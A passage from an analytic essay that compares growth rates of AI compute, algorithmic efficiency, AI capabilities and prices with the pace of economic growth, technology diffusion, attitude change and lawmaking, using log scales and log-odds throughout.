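which is close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributes 1.25 a year and better chips 0.40, so about three quarters of the growth comes from spending. The split is approximate because the periods differ. The chip figure is also an average of uneven progress. As Epoch AI notes, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 49% a year, AI chips are improving only slightly faster than the 42% of Moore's law.

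Spending cannot grow like this for long. At the same pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $43 billion in three years. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already nearly $1 trillion a year. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown. As their share of that total rises, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can produce chips.

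Some of the extra spending has gone on longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects training runs for frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to a functional measure. It is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so it rises when developers get the same result from less computing. To turn the 700-fold gain that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports for GPT-2's pretraining loss between 2019 and 2026 into a yearly rate, we take the seventh root:

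700^(1/7) = e^(6.551/7) = e^0.936 = 2.55

The compute needed to get the same result fell by about 61% a year, so efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and doubled roughly every nine months.

The estimated rate depends on the method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Patel and Han used small training budgets and judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, so their estimate may miss gains that appear only in large models. It may also miss gains from methods that companies have kept secret.

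Multiplying the fivefold growth in compute by the 2.5-fold growth in efficiency gives "effective compute", which grows nearly 13-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation using 4.5-fold growth for compute and threefold for algorithms. It then multiplies the result by another three for improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tool use, for a total of more than 30-fold a year. This last factor has the weakest support because it comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic.

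Improving efficiency also takes resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady technical progress has needed ever more research. AI models now do some of this research, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Still, a better algorithm makes every later training run cheaper, whereas a developer has to pay for a bigger run each time.

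### Prices and capabilities

Users notice these trends first in the price per token. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge. It fell 286-fold in 23 months, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and level of performance.

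These prices are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models cost far more. Reasoning models also write many more tokens for each answer, so the price of a finished task can fall more slowly than the price of a token. Competition can also lead companies to accept smaller profits and cut prices without any technical advance.

METR's task-length measure is the easiest measure of capabilities to convert into a growth rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on most of the tasks, fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and takes the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the task in human working time, and the model usually works several times faster. GPT-5 would not necessarily be able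 to take over two hours of an employee's day, because the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems and the people METR times do not know the project beforehand.

The 89-day doubling time covers only the period since 2024. With earlier starting dates, METR finds doubling times of 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold growth per year) and 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (3.6-fold). The 89-day figure relies most on long tasks, for which the data are weakest. METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

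Models improve more slowly when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions that frontier models can answer at this rate had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the recent growth comes from letting models reason at length.

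The main AI trends, in the same units, are:

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.61 |
| Training cost | recent trend | 3.5-fold | 1.25 |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (GPT-2's loss) | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 0.94 |
| Tokens per dollar (GPT-3.5's level) | 2022–2024 | 19-fold | 2.95 |
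| Task length | 2019–2025 | 3.6-fold | 1.29 |
| Task length | since 2024 | 17-fold | 2.86 |
| Task length without written reasoning | since 2019 | 2-fold | 0.69 |

A rate based on perplexity would be much lower than the others listed. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaningful percentage growth rate because its zero point is arbitrary, but its rise sped up from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived.

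Spending may have helped here as well. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power for each answer. A higher score can therefore reflect a better model, more spending on computing for each question, or both, and the index does not separate them.

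## How fast economies grow and new technologies come into use

A better chip or a more capable AI model changes an economy only once people produce something with it. Technical performance, the number of people and firms using a technology, and economic output therefore grow at different rates.

### Two million years of output

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes the history of world output as three successive exponential "growth modes."

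| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | AD 2020 |

The figure for industry, 11.6% a year, is the growth rate of the new mode alone. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. In Hanson's model, the old mode still slows total growth.

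Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, expressed as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. He looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% miss counts equally in the Stone Age and in 1990. Simply adding exponentials together took four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that was hard to interpret. Hanson preferred to combine three:

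output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes, and a controls how abruptly one replaces the other. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, and as a approaches zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

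The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With a = 0.094, industry's weight takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths. In 2020 the weights are equal, so the growth rate should be

(0.0008 + 0.110) / 2 = 0.055

or 5.7% a year. Actual growth is well below that.

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. The closer fit is less impressive given that his curve has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two.

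The early data are also very weak. Nobody recorded output, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, using a relation between population growth and output per person in poor societies. Hanson used only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. That increase amounts to 5.6 doublings, or one every 221,000 years. These two rough guesses nearly determine the hunting mode's doubling time.

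Many of the later figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones admitted that for some regions they had nothing to base early estimates on. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted an exponentially rising curve. Exponentials fitted to these figures will therefore partly reflect the assumptions used to produce them.

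Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. Industry's estimated doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the model predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when output actually grew 37-fold. Since 2000, growth has been slower than Hanson's curve implies. World output took 19 years to double, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compared with about 13 on Hanson's curve.

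Roodman fits a rival model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks. The growth rate is roughly proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. On a suitable graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves around a straight line. But in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he concedes that growth may be better described as episodic. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to the model's predictions, with a p-value of about 0.1. He also doubts that sophisticated statistics add much to verbal argument when the data are so bad.

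In both models, growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago. It is much harder to establish from these numbers whether growth sped up in a few jumps or continuously.

### Growth today

The figures for recent decades are much better. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average growth of American output since 1947 at 3.1% a year as well.

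Growth figures for single quarters are less reliable. Econbrowser reported a first official estimate of 3.4% annual growth for the third quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised this to 4.3%. That revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than most estimates of AI's effect on growth so far.

GDP can grow simply because more people are working. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, removes that effect and is closer to what technology contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019. That is clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but almost exactly the average since 1947. In manufacturing it has grown by only 0.3% a year.

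| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US output | since 1947 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| US output per person | since 1820 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| US output per hour | since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| US output per hour | 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| US output per hour | since late 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |

Doubling times suggest exponential growth, and economists usually assume it. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) challenge this assumption for total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Across countries and periods, they find that it grows linearly, rising by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. Professional forecasts also fit linear growth better than exponential growth. If productivity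 growth is linear, the steady percentage growth of economies over the past century came partly from other causes, such as more capital per worker, and there is less reason to expect it to continue.

### What the statistics miss

Real output is total spending adjusted for changes in prices. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians have to decide how much extra output it represents. If they underestimate the improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

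An error in a product's price affects measured growth in proportion to the product's share of spending. If light made up 1% of spending, the yearly error of 3.6% that Nordhaus found in its price would lower measured growth by only 0.036 percentage points. An enormous improvement in one product can therefore barely affect measured GDP. This calculation leaves out how much the rest of the economy depends on the product.

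GDP also leaves out what free services are worth to their users. It values goods at their market prices, so it counts the advertising that pays for a search engine but not the benefit to the people who use it. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Even when a product has a price, GDP leaves out the difference between that price and what buyers would have been willing to pay. Better statistics would not fix this, because GDP is not meant to measure that benefit.

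Official GDP figures may also leave out some investment. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that American GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the figures fully included the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described another source of error, which they called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, reorganise its work and build new software and databases. The national accounts record the hours spent on this but miss much of the resulting asset, because improvements such as better-organised work are not sold.

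Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its processes, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, which is too pessimistic because it doesn't count the value of what the five workers are building. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production, and with the new processes they make 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, which overstates the real improvement of 10% since the start.

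In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) similarly argues that faster work on individual tasks with AI does not automatically raise a firm's productivity and that complementary investments "matter enormously". The J-curve is a plausible explanation for why gains come late, but weak productivity figures are equally consistent with a technology that will never raise productivity much. Evidence that firms are making these hidden investments would help distinguish the two possibilities, as would a prediction of the date by which productivity should rise.

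### How technologies spread

How quickly a technology spreads can differ from how quickly it improves. It can improve quickly while few people use it, or spread for decades after it has stopped improving.

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve. One explanation is that people imitate existing users. There are few users to imitate at first and few non-users left at the end, so adoption is fastest in the middle. Another explanation is that people gain different amounts from the technology, and more find it worthwhile as its price falls. Both can produce a logistic curve, so it is not possible to tell the cause from the shape alone.

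If everyone eventually adopts, the time to go from 10% to 90% is

4.39 / r

where r is the slope in log-odds. A technology with r = 0.5 a year needs about nine years. The calculation is only as good as the assumed ceiling, since many products never reach everyone.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag measures the time until a technology first comes into use in a country, not how much people there go on to use it.

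Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. For example, a country can have mobile phones within a few years of their invention and still have far fewer per person than a rich country. In the paper's model, the two trends in adoption and use account for 80% of the widening income gap since 1820.

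The claim that diffusion is speeding up is well supported for when technologies first reach a country, but it poorly describes how intensively they are then used. Simple comparisons also exaggerate how much sooner technologies arrive. As of 2026, the longest lag that can be recorded for a technology invented in 2000 is 26 years, and a simple average leaves out countries that have not yet adopted it. The result also depends on which invention is chosen as the starting point. Generative AI appears to have spread very quickly if measured from ChatGPT in 2022, but much more slowly if measured from the first neural networks in the 1950s.

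Research on the latest technologies is at an early stage. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* lists the study *Is Technology Diffusion Accelerating?* as still in progress.

### How widely people use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely because surveys count different things. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask individual Americans about generative AI, including how often they use it at work. Their first results, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), suggested that it had spread faster overall than personal computers or the internet, and about as fast as personal computers at work, measured from each technology's first mass-market product.

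*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, uses a Census Bureau survey for its data on firms. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports the main results of a separate project that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
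|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | just over half | August 2025 |
| US workers who used it for work in the past week | 23% | late 2024 |
| US workers who use it every working day | 9% | late 2024 |
| US work hours in which people use it | nearly 6% | August 2025 |
| US firms that have adopted AI | about 18% | end of 2025 |
| Businesses in four countries that report using AI | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

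The gap between 18% and 69% is too large for differences between countries alone to explain. Most American firms are very small, and a survey of chief executives and finance directors probably reaches larger ones. The questions may also define use differently. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot could reasonably answer yes or no.

According to Gowder's summary of the Federal Reserve note, over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. A rise from 18% to 20% in half a year is an increase of 0.26 a year in log-odds. At that pace, the share of firms using AI would take about another decade to rise from 20% to 80%. This is a rough projection based on firms' stated expectations, and use could easily spread faster as the models improve.

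Firms have been quicker to adopt AI than to use it intensively, much like the countries Comin and Mestieri studied. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of American executives and calls adoption "widespread but shallow".

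Hours of work are the most useful measure for estimating an effect on output. In the late-2024 survey, people reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If they had used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4%. They may instead have spent some of it on longer breaks or on work that customers do not notice. Baslandze and colleagues also find that measured productivity gains are smaller than those executives perceive.

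Economists disagree about whether AI's effect is visible in national productivity yet. Carollo and colleagues think the effect is small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that came before generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas sees signs of AI in data that statisticians had revised sharply upwards by March 2026. The timing favours the first view, because productivity growth since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed, and few firms used AI much in the next two. AI could still have contributed in 2026, when models were far more capable.

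The disagreement about the future is wider. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the views of two economists. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that very large gains were hard to derive from the tasks AI could then do, while Brynjolfsson expects potentially massive gains. Acemoglu's argument depends heavily on which tasks AI can do, and AI can do many more now than it could in 2024.

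### What the data-centre boom adds to output

Building AI infrastructure can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because spending on construction and equipment counts as investment. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that this investment will average 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took during their booms.

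The effect on output so far is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that the buildout had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers, and imports add nothing to American output. That leaves

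1.3% × 0.25 = 0.33%

of GDP in extra domestic production, close to the model's answer. The model also allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing.

Furman's estimate is for the level of GDP. Spread over the period since the boom began in mid-2024, it adds a little over a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Including the effect of higher share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6%. Neither figure includes any productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large".

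A much higher figure circulated in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman pointed out at the time that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more and growth would not have nearly stopped. The 92% is a share of recorded growth, while the 0.3% comes from a comparison with a hypothetical economy that had no boom.

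The newer estimate depends on a single model, and the import share is an assumption. Furman says trade data point to an even higher share, which would make the effect smaller. In the simulation, GDP is about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 if above-trend spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, and about 0.7% higher if it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP each year.

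## How fast attitudes, laws and institutions change

Social change has no overall measure like GDP, but two sociologists have studied the gap between it and technical change. The American William Ogburn introduced the idea of "cultural lag" in 1922, and the German Hartmut Rosa argues that modern societies accelerate in three ways.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

Ogburn separated material culture, such as tools, factories and goods, from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. When material conditions change, the old customs and laws fit less well until they change too, and the time in between is the lag. Ogburn's later definition, which *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) quotes, requires only that one of two connected parts "changes before or in greater degree than the other", so either part can change first.

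Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Before compensation laws, an injured American worker had to sue the employer, who could escape liability by showing that the worker or a colleague had been careless. This mattered less when accidents were few. Ogburn estimated that industrial accidents were killing about 3,500 men a year by 1870, and concluded that the country began to need compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

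The end of this lag is well documented. Five of the 48 states had compensation laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 had them by January 1922. The laws spread quickly once the first states had acted, with the log-odds of a state having one rising by 0.41 a year. The start of the lag is much less certain. Ogburn had no accident records for 1870, so he applied a death rate based on 1913 figures to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. He also had to judge when the law should have changed. If we measure from 1884, when Germany already had such a scheme, the American lag shrinks to about 31 years.

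Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, calls the cultural lag hypothesis unmeasurable and unfalsifiable. Brinkman and Brinkman, who find the concept useful, quote the complaint that a theory with lags in it "can be reconciled with virtually any configuration" of facts. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the hypothesis stayed popular for so long because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure objectively. An older objection is that cultural lag does not explain social change. Allport, in *Social Change*, a review of Ogburn's book, argued that individuals cause such change, and that laws of culture which leave out their behaviour only describe it.

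Technology does not always change first. Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* cites Max Weber and Lynn White, who argued that cultural change came before the rise of modern technology in Europe. Ogburn himself accepted early Buddhism in India as a case of religion driving other changes. Laws can also come before the technology needed to meet them. In 1970 the US Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the mid-1970s, before carmakers had equipment that could meet the target. Regulators later postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year.

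Briggle and Mitcham add that when technology and institutions fit poorly, people can slow or redirect the technology instead of making the institutions catch up. A lag is most useful for comparing speeds when it runs between two events that anyone can date. Technologies have such lags too. Ogburn and his colleague Gilfillan estimated in 1933 that the median invention took 33 years to go from origin to commercial readiness.

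### Rosa's three accelerations

In *What is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding-up of transport, communication and production. Social change accelerates when people switch jobs, partners and political parties more often, and when family structures and artistic styles don't last as long. The pace of life accelerates when people pack more activities and experiences into a day.

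Faster machines alone should make life less hurried, because

time needed = amount of activity / speed

If vehicles become twice as fast and people travel three times as far, they spend 50% more time travelling. Time therefore becomes scarce only if activity grows faster than technology speeds it up. Rosa cites a 1975 study of 2,406 Americans in which people with dishwashers spent one more minute a day at home than people without them, and people with washing machines spent four more. The comparison is weak evidence because larger households have more reason to buy these machines, but it does not suggest that appliances freed much time.

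The second acceleration is the hardest to test. Rosa (2011), in *Aceleración social*, concedes that no one has solved how to measure the rate of social change, because sociologists do not agree on which indicators matter. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who defined the present as the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to the future, so that the present gets shorter as change speeds up. Rosa applies this idea to work and the family, which gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. He thinks both once changed over several generations, later about once a generation, and now within a single generation.

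Data on the pace of life are better, and recent figures go against Rosa. Aeon analysed how 236,591 Americans spent their time between 2003 and 2019. Over that period, people switched between places less often, did a narrower variety of things and slept longer. The share who always felt rushed fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016, and people with internet access had a slower pace of life than people without it. Perceived working speed fell in some other rich countries and rose in others.

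Earlier surveys fit Rosa better. Scientific American's *Where Does Your Time Go?* reports that the share of Americans who always felt rushed rose from 24% in 1965 to 34% in 2004, and Wajcman's *Pressed for Time* also describes a growing shortage of time. Rosa expects acceleration to come in waves, so a 16-year slowdown does not refute his theory, which covers modernity since the eighteenth century. He also argues that people do several things at once, which time-use studies record poorly. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

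### Attitudes in log-odds

Opinion surveys allow more exact comparisons. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021. In log-odds, approval went from −3.18 to 2.75 in 63 years:

(2.75 + 3.18) / 63 = 0.094 a year

At that pace, a view takes 47 years to go from 10% to 90% support. The actual pace was 0.18 a year up to 1968, 0.07 from then until 1997, and 0.09 afterwards. The first figure is the least reliable because, as Gallup notes, its 1958 question was worded differently. If true approval that year was 5% instead of 4%, the rate for the first decade drops to 0.16.

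Other American survey series put this in perspective:

| Measure | Period | Share | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the federal government | 1964–1974 | 77% to 36% | −0.18 |
| Approval of interracial marriage | 1958–2021 | 4% to 94% | 0.094 |
| Support for same-sex marriage | 1996–2021 | 27% to 70% | 0.074 |
| Always feeling rushed | 1965–2004 | 24% to 34% | 0.013 |

The figures for trust come from the American National Election Studies, in which respondents say how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Trust fell sharply during the Vietnam War and Watergate, about twice as fast as approval of interracial marriage rose. The feeling of being rushed, which is more a report of experience than an opinion, changed about seven times more slowly.

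Support for same-sex marriage, a common example of unusually rapid change, rose by 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 1.4 for interracial marriage. In log-odds, however, it rose slightly more slowly than support for interracial marriage. The two measures rank them differently because Gallup's series on same-sex marriage covers only the middle of the scale, where a given change in log-odds produces the largest change in percentage points.

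The choice of scale also changes the comparison between age groups. Gallup's figures for interracial marriage are:

| Age | Approval in 1991 | Approval in 2021 | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 64% | 98% | 34 | 3.32 |
| 30–49 | 56% | 97% | 41 | 3.23 |
| 50 and over | 27% | 91% | 64 | 3.31 |

Gallup concludes that the gap between generations has shrunk, which is true in percentage points. In log-odds, all three groups moved almost equally far, as if the same influence had acted on everyone. The match is partly luck, because the youngest group's log-odds would have risen by only 2.90 if 97% of them had approved instead of 98%.

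American law on interracial marriage changed well before most people's views did, and no new technology was involved. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, when only about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* dates the first majority approval to 1997, thirty years later.

### Changing minds and changing generations

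Public opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because young adults with different views replace older people who die. In a population of stable size, replacement alone changes a view's support each year by

(n − d) / L

where n is the share of new adults who hold the view, d is the share among those who die, and L is the length of adult life, about 60 years.

The formula shows why replacement is slow. Even if every new adult held a view and none of the people who died held it, support would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year and would take 48 years to go from 10% to 90%. Real generations are less divided. In 1991 the youngest and oldest groups in Gallup's poll were 37 points apart on interracial marriage, so replacement alone would raise approval by about 0.6 points a year. But approval rose by 1.25 points a year between 1997 and 2021.

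Gallup's age groups also put a limit on how much replacement can explain. Roughly half of the adults of 2021 were not yet adults in 1991. Suppose all of them approved, while the older half kept their 1991 views. No age group was above 64% in 1991, so overall approval in 2021 could not have passed about

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64% = 82%

It reached 94%, so many people must have changed their minds. The calculation leaves out immigration and differences in lifespan between groups, but neither is likely to explain a 12-point gap.

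Researchers can separate the two causes more precisely by fitting a line to many years of survey answers:

support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The part due to changed minds is b times the number of years that have passed, and the part due to replacement is c times the rise in the average birth year of adults. Baunach used this method on a national survey in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (2011) and found that about two-thirds of the shift towards acceptance came from people changing their minds and one-third from replacement.

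The method cannot show why people changed their minds. Age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so the method cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of living through the same events as everyone else. For attitudes to marriage, events seem the more likely cause, because people of all ages changed their views in the same direction.

### From proposal to enforcement

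A law changes on a specific date, so the speed of legal change is usually measured by how long it took. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's legislators signed the final text in June 2024. The bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was to follow in August 2026, along with most of the remaining rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

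The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out halfway through the process, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. Legislators can therefore respond to some technical change during a slow procedure, though adding rules late leaves less time to work out the details.

| Law | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to main application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
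| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act (original timetable) | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 2 months | 5 years 3 months |
| New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic guns | 9 days | 2 days | 11 days |

The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that week, they would not have begun until mid-2028. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

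The average time taken to pass enacted laws makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out bills that are still pending or have failed. Times also vary widely, even under the same procedure. The Twenty-sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, was ratified 100 days after Congress approved it in 1971, while the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay, took from 1789 to 1992.

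Governments can act much faster in an emergency. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Six days later, the government issued an order restricting sales of most semi-automatic weapons. Parliament received the bill for a permanent ban on 1 April and passed it on 10 April. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. The company restored the service in Italy about four weeks later, after making changes.

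These examples show that institutions have no fixed limit on how fast they can act. But emergency orders usually draw on existing powers, which can take years to establish. The Italian authority could act within months of a new product's release because it already had the GDPR, which had taken more than six years to go from proposal to application.

### A stochastic model of 148 countries and territories

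Dates of laws do not show how a whole political system usually moves. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, studied yearly figures for 148 countries and territories from 1992 to 2022. They described each country in each year by three numbers: an index of democracy, an index of inequality, and the logarithm of GDP per person. Together these numbers make up the country's state, x. The model has the form

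dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x)) dW

F, the drift, is the average direction and speed of change for a country in state x. D, the diffusion, sets how widely actual changes scatter around that average, and dW is random noise. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate F and D from the data. Roughly, the average yearly change among countries in similar states gives F, and the average squared change gives D.

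Separating drift from noise matters because noise can hide a real long-run tendency in a decade of data. In a simplified case with one measure and constant F and D, drift moves the measure by FT over T years, while noise spreads the possible outcomes by about √(2DT). If drift is 0.02 a year and the typical random change in one year is 0.1, noise is five times as large as drift in the first year. The two become equal only after 25 years, when each comes to 0.5.

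In the fitted model, how a country typically changes depends on where it starts. Poor and middle-income countries tend to move towards moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. Rich countries tend to settle at either low or high democracy. Between those two levels of democracy is an unstable region where the average trend is weak and random variation is large, so a country there could plausibly move towards either one. When Bae and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times from the position of the United States in 1992, the results for 2022 varied widely in both democracy and inequality.

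To find atypical changes, the researchers calculated the probability, p, of a change at least as unusual as the one that occurred. They converted it into a score:

score = −log₁₀ p

A score of 2 means a one-in-a-hundred change, and a score of 3 means a one-in-a-thousand change. Average scores rose around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Scores also peaked in individual countries, including South Korea in 1998 (during the Asian financial crisis), China in 2010 and the United States in 2017. A single peak is weak evidence of a special event, because with 148 countries and 30 yearly changes each, about 44 changes would score 2 or more by chance even if the model were perfect.

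Further scores use the following year to measure whether a country returned to a plausible course. By the year after the 2020 shock, highly democratic countries were on average much closer to a plausible course, while highly unequal countries were still far from one. The model can also be used to compare how probable a country's history is in its actual order and in reverse. On average, the actual order was more probable in all eight world regions, which suggests that political and economic change has a direction. In 2020, the average yearly change briefly went in the opposite direction.

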